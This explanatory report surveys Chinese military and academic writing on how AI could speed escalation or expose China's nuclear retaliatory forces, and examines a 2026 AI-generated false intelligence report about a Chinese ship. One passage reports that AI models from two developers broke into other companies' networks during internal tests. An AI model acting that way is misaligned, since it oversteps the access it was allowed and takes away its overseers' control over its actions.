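# Chinese strategists on artificial intelligence, escalation and the survival of China's nuclear deterrent

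## China's nuclear forces and the people who write about them

Since the mid-2010s, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, have regularly published articles on how artificial intelligence (AI) will change war, as have engineers in the country's defence industry and academics at its universities. Part of this literature deals with nuclear weapons. Some authors fear that automated systems will make a crisis move too fast for leaders to manage, or that AI will help the United States find the missiles and submarines China keeps for retaliation. Others expect those forces to survive, or want AI for China's own warning and command systems. Judging the disagreement requires knowing what China has built and how much weight to give each kind of author.

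### Six terms and two countries

Suppose country A has several thousand nuclear warheads and country B has 100 nuclear missiles. B does not want to start a nuclear war, but it wants A to know that enough of its missiles would survive any attack to destroy some of A's cities. Retaliation by the surviving forces is called a second strike. Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons and command links survive the attack to carry out a second strike. Targeting B's missiles instead of its cities is called counterforce.

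A small nuclear force's ability to retaliate depends heavily on how many missiles survive a first strike. Suppose country A can destroy 90 of country B's 100 missiles and intercept half of the other ten, so that five arrive. If better sensors let A destroy 98, two survive and one arrives. Destroying eight more missiles has cut B's retaliation by four-fifths. Li Bin, a Chinese arms-control specialist, reasons this way about the United States in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* (2025), arguing that an American first strike would leave so few Chinese weapons that a small number of interceptors could deal with them.

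Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. While B can count on its five missiles, A gains nothing from an attack and B has little reason to expand. If B can count on only one, it starts building more. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that applies once a confrontation is under way. If B's leaders think their missiles will soon be destroyed, they have a reason to fire them first. A's leaders can guess this, which gives them a reason to strike before B does. B could also adopt launch on warning, which means firing after it detects an incoming attack but before the warheads land. B would then avoid losing its missiles on the ground, but it might launch them because of a false alarm.

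Chinese authors do not all use "strategic stability" in this narrow sense. Li describes a school that uses it broadly, to mean the overall steadiness of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. He associates this school with Men Honghua of Tongji University. Li and military scholars such as Lu Yin use the narrow meaning. According to Li, the broad meaning has more influence among foreign policy practitioners, while the narrow one prevails among those who study nuclear strategy and attend nuclear dialogues. Most writing on AI and nuclear forces uses the narrow meaning.

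### No first use and the uncounted arsenal

China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and has pledged ever since not to use nuclear weapons first. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, traces the thinking behind this to Mao Zedong, who wanted the bomb as protection against "nuclear blackmail" and otherwise dismissed it as a paper tiger. The current wording comes from a State Council Information Office white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which promises no first use "at any time and under any circumstances" and a nuclear capability at the "minimum level required for national security". It also says China is improving its early warning, command and control, missile penetration of defences, rapid response and survivability. The Arms Control Association,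 in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), called the white paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in about 20 years.

China's peacetime handling of its warheads is consistent with its no-first-use pledge. The standard public estimate of the arsenal is *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the missiles, most of them in regional depots and a hardened central site in the Qinling mountains. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, controls their release. Keeping warheads in depots makes it hard for a country to launch a surprise attack, but it also means the country needs time to prepare to retaliate.

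Doubts about China's no-first-use policy concern extreme cases. Cheng finds that China still follows the policy in doctrine and operations, but points to a 2004 PLA text, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, which suggests that the leadership might consider first use if its existence were at stake. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks China's nuclear forces with conventional ones. The second exception matters a good deal for the AI debate, because much of what Chinese authors fear is a conventional strike that AI has made accurate enough to disarm China.

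For decades China protected its nuclear arsenal by keeping its size secret, a method Li calls "quantitative ambiguity". China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s but kept too few to survive an attack. An attacker that had destroyed 20 missiles could not be sure that there were not 25, and the few it missed could destroy several cities. The method costs almost nothing, but it fails once the opponent can count the missiles. As American detection improved, Li writes, China turned to mobility, putting missiles on road vehicles and in submarines. The United States responded by strengthening its search for Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and by working on ways to watch mobile missiles from space.

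### The force in 2026

Kristensen and colleagues give these figures for the present force:

| Part of the force | Estimate | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | about 620 | Includes warheads for missiles still entering service |
| Launchers for land-based missiles that can carry nuclear warheads | about 775 | Many have no nuclear mission |
| Intercontinental launchers among them | 475 | Over 300 may have missiles |
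| New silos | about 350 | 320 for solid-fuel missiles in three desert fields, 30 for liquid-fuel missiles in the mountains |
| DF-26 intermediate-range launchers | about 300 | Perhaps 100 nuclear warheads for the whole group |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 6 | Type 094, with 12 missile tubes each |
| Bombers with a nuclear mission | about 20 | H-6N, carrying one ballistic missile each |

Of the 475 intercontinental launchers, between 100 and 140 are road-mobile and the rest are silos. The exact split depends on how many unfinished silos the total includes. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires the missile. Most of the argument over whether AI could track China's deterrent on land concerns these vehicles and the DF-26s that have a regional nuclear role.

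China's warhead total is uncertain. The Pentagon puts the stockpile in the low 600s, and Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce that number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon also believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 desert silos. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reported that allegation alongside Beijing's restated promise to keep a minimum force. The researchers at the Federation of American Scientists saw no widespread loading in imagery from several commercial satellite companies, though they do not rule it out. American forecasts also deserve some caution. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 by 1994, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the stockpile in the low 200s. Even 1,500 warheads, which the Pentagon once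 projected for 2035, would be less than half the present American stockpile.

Silos cannot move, and anyone with commercial satellite pictures can plot them, about three kilometres apart. Their protection comes from their number and from their location, too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach. If only a third of them hold missiles and an attacker cannot tell which, some of the old ambiguity about where China's missiles are remains. The number of silos can also overstate how many missiles China is able to launch. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly, and satellite images from that spring showed covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs.

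The submarines are the weakest part of the force for now. The first Type 094s were by one estimate about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian boats, although later ones are probably quieter. Their newest missile, the JL-3, has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres. It cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, next to the submarines' main base on Hainan Island. A submarine would have to sail north, probably to the Bohai Sea, to threaten even the north-western corner. The Pentagon describes the patrols as "near-continuous", but satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed the whole fleet in port, with four submarines at the Hainan base and two at the shipyard.

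The DF-26 can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and at least one brigade, at Korla in Xinjiang, reportedly trains for both missions. Specialists call such mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, sensors or command links "entanglement". In a crisis, an American commander who saw a DF-26 preparing to fire could not easily tell whether its warhead was nuclear, and an American strike on conventional DF-26s might destroy nuclear ones.

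It is less clear whether China is also moving to launch on warning, which Chinese texts call "early warning counterstrike". Cheng thinks this is likely. Kristensen and colleagues note that China has perhaps five early-warning satellites and holds rapid-launch drills, but think the equipment would also suit a country that only wants to disperse its missiles quickly in a crisis.

### Intelligentization

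The PLA describes its modernization as a sequence from mechanization to informatization, which linked weapons and sensors through networks, and then to intelligentization (*zhinenghua*). Intelligentization means building the force around AI. Su and Yuan (2023) trace the term through official documents in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. It appeared in the 2015 defence white paper, where the government's English version used "smart". Xi Jinping called for faster development of an intelligent military at the party congress in October 2017, and the 2019 white paper introduced "intelligentized warfare". According to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, the PLA now pursues informatization and intelligentization together, with goals for 2027, the army's centenary, and for 2035. Chinese strategists speak of "overtaking on the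 bend", meaning that a change of technology may let the PLA pass a stronger rival it could not otherwise catch. The leadership's backing for intelligentization as a slogan attracts authors, so the volume of writing about it is poor evidence of what the PLA has fielded.

### Whose words count

Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, sorts Chinese sources by how authoritative they are in The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* (2019). He treats party documents and senior officials' speeches as authoritative, and books and articles by academics and think-tank experts as non-authoritative, although these writers may know about internal discussions and sometimes influence them. Military publications fall in between and vary a good deal.

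The white papers, the government's position papers and Xi's own speeches are the sources closest to policy. They commit the state but give little detail. Xi has told the PLA to become a "world-class" force by mid-century, but Wuthnow points out that nobody outside the leadership, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say what that means.

The Academy of Military Science, which reports to the Central Military Commission, is best known for *The Science of Military Strategy*. Thirty-five researchers wrote the 2013 edition and coordinated it with the relevant PLA departments, according to Peter Mattis's *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015). The PLA's National Defense University publishes a book with the same title, so a reference to *The Science of Military Strategy* may mean either work. The university's 2020 edition, which has new material on intelligentization, is a core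 textbook for senior officers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. Both books show what their institutions teach, which is not the same as what Xi has decided. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists drew on the academy's book for a report that China could put its nuclear weapons on high alert, and his *Chinese Military Strategy* (2017) describes later discussions with some of the book's authors. Cheng draws on Kulacki's work to warn that such texts neither dictate the leadership's views nor necessarily reflect them.

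*PLA Daily* is the Central Military Commission's newspaper, and its editorials carry the official line. Foreign scholars writing about AI usually cite its signed essays, which an editor has approved but which express the opinions of the officers who wrote them. In 2021, for instance, Xu Lin and two co-authors called AI a key variable for global strategic stability in one such essay.

Officers and military academics who publish in journals under their own names carry less authority, even if they work at the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University or the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university. An employer's prestige does not turn an article into doctrine. Mattis gives the example of *Unrestricted Warfare*, which two colonels wrote as individuals but many foreign readers took for a Chinese master plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's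 Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* also cautions that PLA officers who propose grand theories of information warfare often speak only for themselves.

Engineers in the defence industry publish in journals such as *Command Control & Simulation* and *Cruise Missiles*, which carried an article on AI and nuclear weapons in 2020. They are far removed from decisions on nuclear policy, but they may know better than a general whether a sensor or an algorithm can do what strategists expect of it.

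The civilian centres are furthest from military doctrine. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has ties to the Ministry of State Security, and the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) belongs to the Foreign Ministry, so their researchers write for people in government, though not for the officers who draw up war plans. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies answers to the city's government. Fudan University in Shanghai and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (Tsinghua CISS) in Beijing are academic, and Tsinghua CISS is also the main Chinese host of talks with American experts on military AI. Much of the most explicit writing on AI and the US–China nuclear balance comes from these civilian centres. Yuan cites recent examples from the Shanghai Institutes' journal, *Global Review*, and from CICIR's *Contemporary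 International Relations*.

The most detailed statements tend to come from the people with the least authority. They are still worth reading because China restricts public discussion of nuclear matters, and Cheng suggests that a published view is probably at least tolerable to the leadership. But Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert whom she cites, doubts that such writing has much effect on decisions under Xi's centralized rule. The literature is therefore a guide to what Chinese specialists believe, but only a weak guide to what China will do.

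### The surveys

Most of this writing exists only in Chinese, and foreign readers know it largely through a few surveys. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an early one, draws on official plans, press reports and technical papers. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), also for CSET, covers 59 more articles, published from 2020 to 2022 by the same kinds of author. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that many of these writers fear uncontrolled escalation. Su and Yuan focus on nuclear command and print the original Chinese beside each translated passage, so that readers of Chinese can check the translations.

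The researchers chose the articles in these studies, so the results can't be read as an opinion poll. Counting how many authors hold a view also gives a university lecturer the same weight as a colonel in the missile force. The first CSET sample stops in 2020 and the second in 2022, before large language models became a central concern for militaries. A subtler problem is that Chinese texts may repeat Western arguments. Su and Yuan identify one passage in which two PLA analysts, listing the uses of AI in nuclear systems, follow a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. When a foreign survey quotes such a passage as Chinese thinking, the Western argument appears to have independent support.

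## The view that AI could carry a crisis out of control

Most specialists in CSET's two surveys expect AI to make military crises harder to manage. Their main fear is inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that no leader intended. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that large-scale military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force thought AI systems would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Sam Bresnick quotes both passages in his CSET article on escalation.

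The reasoning behind such phrases is that a leader who wants to end a crisis short of war needs time to decide, forces that obey, roughly accurate reports, and some idea of what the other side is doing. AI could weaken all of these on both sides at once. This could happen even if nobody wants a war and, in some versions of the argument, even if no machine malfunctions.

### What the two surveys can support

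CSET published Ryan Fedasiuk's earlier survey of 58 articles in 2020. Strategists who discussed strategic stability in these articles most often argued that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and reduce a country's ability to retaliate. They worried particularly about American systems that would leave China less time to respond to an attack or expose its command networks. Their examples included a long-range anti-ship missile with AI guidance, software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and programs that help commanders make decisions.

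Fedasiuk also found that these authors tended to overestimate American military AI. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of what the United States was buying. He compares their articles to the Cold War scare over a "missile gap", when Americans believed that the Soviet Union had many more long-range missiles than it did. An exaggerated fear can still do harm in a crisis, because an officer who expects American systems to strike within minutes will want to act just as quickly. The American armed forces have adopted a good deal of AI since 2020, so the same estimates may be more accurate now.

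For the later survey, Bresnick searched China's main database of academic journals, read 130 articles on military AI and concentrated on 59. People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence industry researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 came from a ministry, companies without clear military links, or authors who gave no affiliation. Over three-quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

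Bresnick picked those 59 papers because they discussed obstacles to developing and fielding AI, so they will contain more doubts about it than the literature as a whole. In his escalation article, he reports that almost every paper he read on AI and escalation said the technology would make dangerous spirals harder to control, but he does not say how many such papers he read. The surveys show only that this fear is common among Chinese defence specialists who write about these risks.

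Censorship probably distorts the sample too, though the direction is unclear. Authors have reason to avoid criticizing the PLA, so Bresnick counted general recommendations ("China should develop better tests") as signs that the author saw a weakness. An officer who criticizes the PLA in print takes a professional risk, which gives the remark some extra weight.

### Faster decisions on both sides

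Military writers often describe combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can strike while its opponent is still working out what has happened. Chinese authors expect AI to shorten this cycle, and most see that as an advantage for the side with the better systems. The shorter cycle becomes dangerous once both sides have such systems.

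Suppose two fleets face each other near a disputed island. Country A's officers need two hours to identify an aircraft, report it and receive an order. Country B deploys software that does the same work in five minutes. B could now sink A's ships before A's officers decide how to respond, so A buys similar software. One night a B patrol aircraft turns towards A's ships. A's software classifies the turn as the start of an attack and readies the ships' missiles. B's software detects the missiles and advises firing first. Both captains have orders to follow such advice if they cannot reach headquarters in time, and neither can. The battle begins before either country's leaders, who need an hour to assemble, can meet.

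This is an example of machine-speed escalation, in which automated systems act and react faster than people can judge. Each program followed its rule without malfunctioning, and each rule looked sensible to the navy that wrote it, but the interaction between the two rules caused the battle.

Bresnick found that Chinese authors expect AI to make combat faster and less predictable, and that they also want more AI to cope with this. If both militaries reason this way, each improvement by one gives the other a reason to hand more work to machines. Some of the Chinese authors apply the argument to computer networks, which no country can fully protect and where an intrusion can do damage very quickly. They think cyberattacks could start or widen a war, and would be most dangerous if they reached the systems that control nuclear weapons.

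Faster software could also help leaders keep control. If a program identifies an aircraft in five minutes instead of two hours, a government could use the other 115 minutes to think. The effect depends on how armed forces use the time they save. Where firing first brings a large advantage, as it may between two fleets within missile range, commanders will be tempted to fire sooner instead. A blockade that lasts for weeks puts much less pressure on them. The Chinese argument is therefore strongest for the opening hours of a battle at sea or in the air, and much weaker for the slower political confrontation that would probably come before it.

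### Decisions left to weapons

Armed forces have a practical reason to let weapons choose their own targets. A remotely controlled drone needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. The Chinese writers Bresnick studied doubt that the PLA could maintain fast, high-capacity links in an intense war, especially for drone video. A drone that loses contact can return to base, circle or continue its mission by itself, and commanders who expect heavy jamming will want it to continue.

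Escalation could then follow. The drone meets something its designers did not foresee, such as a coastguard vessel among fishing boats, and attacks it. The other side cannot tell that software made the choice, assumes that a commander ordered the attack, and retaliates against the drone's base. The government that sent the drone may not know what the drone has done, and the jamming that cut the link also prevents anyone from recalling the remaining drones.

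PLA-affiliated authors quoted by CSET warn that leaving decisions to lethal autonomous weapons "may lead to escalation of conflicts". Others write that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation". The second phrase is rhetoric, but it rests on specific technical worries. Chinese authors note that AI cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, and that sensors have trouble separating military from civilian ships in crowded waters, where much of any fighting around Taiwan or in the South China Sea would take place.

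Some of the Chinese authors surveyed also have a broader fear that people may not be able to control AI systems completely. This fear was fairly speculative when they wrote, but there is now some evidence for it from outside the armed forces. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests. The models were not weapons and were not being used in a crisis. But while carrying out a task, they went well outside the limits their developers had in mind, which is the kind of behaviour the Chinese authors fear from an autonomous weapon.

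Unmanned weapons might make some incidents easier to settle. Shooting down a drone kills nobody, so the government that lost it has less reason to take revenge. A government whose drone attacked by mistake can blame the software and apologize. But the apology helps only if the other side believes it, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation.

### Errors nobody can explain or predict

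Engineers can check a conventional computer program by reading its rules, but most current AI is built on neural networks, which have no such rules to read. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values, and nobody can tell from those values why it took one radar track for a bomber and another for an airliner. Chinese authors, like Western ones, call this the "black box" problem, and several treat it as the main obstacle to trusting AI in war.

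Writers in Bresnick's survey give several reasons to expect mistakes. One is that China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so its AI must learn from exercises and simulations that are smaller and less intense than real combat. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy also complain that the armed forces still keep some of their records on paper. A system trained on exercises may do well in the next exercise but fail in a battle, when enemy ships behave in ways that were absent from its training data.

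An opponent can also deceive an AI system by designing adversarial samples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the system misread them, or by tampering with the data the system learns from. Authors with PLA affiliations, writing in *Foreign Affairs Review*, point to a 2011 cyberattack at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that affected American Predator and Reaper drones. They argue that if the most advanced armed forces in the world could suffer such an intrusion, nobody's systems are safe.

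A wrong answer from an AI program leads to escalation only if somebody acts on it. A program might report, with 94 per cent confidence, that an opponent is preparing to attack, leaving the duty officer ten minutes to respond and no way to see how it reached that figure. Some Chinese authors fear that the officer will accept the report without question, a habit known as automation bias. Others fear that officers will distrust programs they cannot understand and might ignore a correct warning. Training that corrects one of these habits may well encourage the other. One group of authors writes that the same faults in nuclear warning or command systems would "increase the risk of accidental nuclear conflict".

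Some of the technical criticism is out of date. Articles from 2020 to 2022 describe AI as unable to handle abstract ideas or reason beyond mathematical calculation, which is no longer true of the best models. The criticisms of AI's reliability and its ability to explain its answers are less dated. Current language models give fluent reasons for their answers, but those reasons may not be what produced the answers, and the fluency makes mistakes harder to spot.

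### Systems fielded before anyone has tested them

A government that thinks its rival is about to gain an advantage may field an AI system before testing it thoroughly. If the rival cuts its own tests short in response, both countries end up with weapons they don't fully understand, even though each would have preferred to wait if it were sure the other would. Chinese authors quoted by CSET warn that malfunctions in such hastily fielded systems could lead to "uncontrolled conflict escalation".

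Fedasiuk found that Chinese specialists often cite the American lead in AI as a reason to speed up Chinese research and investment. Bresnick found that they also consider the PLA's technical standards and its testing and evaluation practices too weak. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to create an "AI-first" force, which a Chinese officer who wants to cut testing short can cite as a reason.

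Commanders have a selfish reason to insist on tests, since unreliable weapons lose battles. The Chinese strategists Bresnick cites also say that untrustworthy AI may be less effective in war. But testers learn little about how a weapon will affect a tense peacetime encounter by checking whether it hits its target. A missile-defence program could pass every trial on the range and still treat a routine reconnaissance flight as an attack. To find that fault, testers would have to simulate a political crisis, including the behaviour of the other country's systems, about which they know very little.

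### Software the other side cannot read

In a crisis, governments try to predict what their opponent will do by counting its ships, studying its exercises and doctrine, and drawing on what they know about its commanders. Much less of this information helps if software makes or shapes the decisions. Satellite photographs of a missile launcher don't show the threshold at which a program will advise firing it, and an engineer can change that threshold overnight with an update that doesn't alter the launcher's appearance.

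Governments also use small military moves as signals. One might send a single destroyer towards a disputed reef to show concern without threatening an attack. Experienced officers on the other side may recognize the gesture, but a program trained mainly on exercises, in which approaching destroyers are nearly always hostile, may classify it as an attack. The sender cannot allow for this because it does not know how the program was trained. Even if both governments published their code, it would help little, because even the owner of a neural network often cannot predict its behaviour.

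The Chinese authors Bresnick cites also worry that a country cannot be certain whether an adversary has entered its networks. If a drone behaves strangely, its owner has to consider whether it malfunctioned or was sabotaged. The country facing the drone also has to consider whether it is under deliberate attack. Responding firmly makes sense if the attack is deliberate but could be disastrous if the drone malfunctioned. A cautious commander with only a few minutes to decide may assume the attack is deliberate.

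This part of the case rests more on reasoning than on incidents. Armed forces often misread each other even when no software is involved, and a machine that applies the same rule every time might in the long run be easier to predict than an exhausted captain. But an opponent would have to watch the machine in many crises to learn how it behaves, and neither country wants that many crises.

### Forged evidence

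Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video, lets a forger make false evidence quickly and cheaply. Suppose a fake video appears online during a standoff, showing a Chinese patrol ship burning after an American attack. Thousands of accounts repost it. Software that monitors public sources for an intelligence agency collects the copies and counts them as separate reports. A rushed analyst passes on the finding, and the public presses the government to respond before anyone has reached the ship by radio.

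Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of how the PLA sees and uses generative AI in intelligence work, raises the possibility that AI-generated material will make open-source information less useful. It adds that Chinese counterintelligence organizations could use generative AI for this purpose. A state that fills the internet with forgeries to confuse foreign analysts also makes it harder for its own analysts to find out what is true.

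Intelligence agencies can check many forgeries against satellite images, intercepted messages or a ship captain's account. Forgeries are most dangerous in the first hours of a crisis, and when they depict events that no sensor records, such as a private order from a national leader. Officials can also use the possibility of forgery as an excuse to reject genuine evidence, such as a recording that an opponent releases to show it means no harm.

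### War control

These fears are in tension with the much older PLA doctrine of war control, which involves managing the outbreak, scale, pace and ending of a conflict to political advantage. The doctrine holds that skilful leaders can steer a crisis and benefit from it. Chinese texts describe a need to "seize opportunities" that crises create. According to CSET, official PLA guidance from 2013 holds that measured escalation can help achieve political aims.

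A government following the doctrine might answer a foreign visit to Taiwan with exercises close to the island. It would choose the size of the exercises, watch how Washington reacted and add or withdraw forces accordingly. It would then stop, ideally once it had established a new pattern of patrols that it could keep up after the crisis. At each step the leaders would need to know what was happening and be sure that their own forces would go no further than ordered.

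Some of China's recent conduct is consistent with this confidence. Beijing cut military communication channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. A government that was very afraid of losing control would presumably have stayed in contact. But governments also refuse to talk to show anger or avoid an embarrassing conversation, so these episodes do not prove that leaders were applying the doctrine.

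PLA authors acknowledge some limits to war control. The subject is prominent in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, but Chinese views of it have become more cautious over the past few years. Strategists appear optimistic about controlling "informationized local wars", meaning limited conventional wars between networked forces, but are less confident about controlling escalation once nuclear weapons are involved. American researchers have also described Chinese thinking on the subject as underdeveloped.

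### Whether the AI literature contradicts the doctrine

Bresnick argues that the specialists who write about AI "appear to disagree" with this theory of crisis management. There are good reasons for his reading. War control assumes that leaders can raise the pressure by one step, assess the result and then decide on the next. Escalation at machine speed leaves no time between steps to do this. Autonomous weapons may also take a step that nobody ordered, and unreliable analysis makes the result harder to assess. If the specialists are right about these dangers, leaders would find it much harder to control escalation step by step.

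The disagreement is Bresnick's inference, however. In the passages he quotes, Chinese authors warn about AI and escalation, but they do not mention war control or urge the leadership to stop using crises for political gain. Most of the passages describe how AI will affect armed forces in general. The authors' silence on official doctrine does not show that they accept it, since they have professional reasons not to attack it, but it does allow other readings of the passages.

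These strategists may think good AI will restore the control that bad AI takes away. Bresnick's survey supports this reading. The specialists who call AI a "double-edged sword" also expect it to improve surveillance, speed up decisions and make targeting more precise, and they appear to favour developing it. An officer could consistently believe that crises will become uncontrollable for a country with poor AI but more controllable for one with excellent AI, and conclude that the PLA should invest faster. The officer would still have to explain what happens when both sides have excellent AI, and the example of the two fleets suggests that quality alone does not solve the problem.

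A government might also try to exploit the danger. If both sides know that a confrontation could slip out of control, the less fearful side may expect the other to back down first. By this logic, AI makes provocation riskier but perhaps more effective as a threat. The surveys do not show Chinese authors recommending this tactic, but an official could accept every warning in the AI literature and still want to use crises for gain.

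Official guidance does not appear to have changed, and in September 2024 Bresnick saw no indication that Beijing would soon change its approach to military crises. The academic articles he sampled have no authority over doctrine, and PLA textbooks take years to revise. Leaders may have rejected the warnings, may never have received them, or may regard the subject as a technical problem for engineers to solve. The evidence shows a tension between the AI literature and the doctrine, but it does not show that anyone in command has noticed it or intends to resolve it.

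### The Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

In September 2026, CNN revealed an American near miss that gave this debate a real case. That spring, during the war with Iran, a false report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began preparing to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

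*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the events as CNN's four sources described them. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot a question, using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board before officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

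One source called the report "entirely false" and said that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, had not answered a request for comment when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) was published. The account therefore rests on anonymous sources, although there are several and their story is detailed.

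Some of the Chinese authors' mechanisms fit the case and others do not:

| Mechanism | Present in the ship case? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Partly | Aircraft were in the air before the closer check, but people set the pace |
| Decisions left to weapons | No | Officers planned the interception and called it off |
| Errors nobody can explain or predict | Yes | The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the report's familiar format apparently hid the weakness |
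| Systems fielded before testing | Probably | US agencies use different systems and have no single standard for checking AI-generated information |
| Software the other side cannot read | No | Only American systems played a part |
| Forged evidence | No | Nobody is known to have planted false information |

The incident is good evidence for the fears of unexplained error and automation bias. It does not show how two automated forces would react to each other, which is the most alarming part of the Chinese argument. Biddle points out that the chatbot was under direct human supervision when it nearly misled the United States into a war. Requiring a human decision would not have helped, because humans made all the decisions. The operation was stopped because somebody went back to the source material in time.

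*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites Shen Yi of Fudan University, who said that AI appeals to the American military because it shortens analysis and speeds up decisions, and that risks arise when speed comes before verification. The analysts in the article called for China and the United States to cooperate on AI safety. Shen is a civilian academic speaking to a newspaper, so his remarks are a poor guide to what the PLA concluded.

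Other Chinese readers were less willing to blame AI. 环球时报's *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), from the paper's Chinese edition, reported that many people online accused the US military of using AI as an excuse for its own poor analysis. They recalled the false intelligence on weapons of mass destruction before the invasion of Iraq, and the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The objection is fair, since American intelligence made grave mistakes long before chatbots existed. But AI seems to have made it easier for one analyst to turn a mistaken guess into a polished report, without the colleagues who might once have questioned the guess while helping to write the report.

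Boarding the ship would have been much less certain to lead to war than the anonymous quotation suggests. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the dispute remained diplomatic. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted or someone had died.

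Chinese leaders would then have faced the problem that war control is supposed to solve. They would have known that the accusation was false, but probably not that a chatbot had produced it, so it would have looked the same to them as a deliberate American provocation. The doctrine would have encouraged them to choose a measured response and look for some advantage in the crisis. Meanwhile Washington, still believing the report, would have read their anger as an attempt to protect a nuclear shipment.

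## The view that American AI could expose China's retaliatory forces

Chinese authors fear a deliberate attack as well as an unplanned war started by the accidents and misreadings described so far. China's ability to retaliate depends heavily on keeping missile launchers and submarines hidden. These authors think AI may let the United States find enough of them to make a disarming first strike look possible.

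Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, give the fullest version of this argument. Ding Yi works at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao at Fudan University, so both write as civilian academics. *Global Review* published their full text in Chinese, as *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*. With some additions from other Chinese authors, the argument has five steps:

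1. AI combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors, so the United States can find launchers and submarines that China has hidden.
2. AI shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, so accurate conventional weapons can destroy launchers before they move.
3. Better missile defences stop the few missiles that survive.
4. The United States may therefore come to believe that a first strike would work.
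5. China cannot rule this out, so it has to prepare for it.

The later steps depend heavily on the first, because a small missile defence matters only if a first strike leaves few missiles for it to stop.

Yuan cites a 2019 article by Luo Yi in *World Affairs* and a 2020 article by Wu Xiaolong, Shi Zhaozu and Xia Liangbing in *Cruise Missiles* for the warning that AI could make it easier to search for, track and target an opponent's nuclear weapons. This would weaken the opponent's second strike and give its leaders less time to decide. However, Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI changes the form of war, conclude that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and leaves nuclear stability intact.

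### Conventional weapons as a nuclear threat

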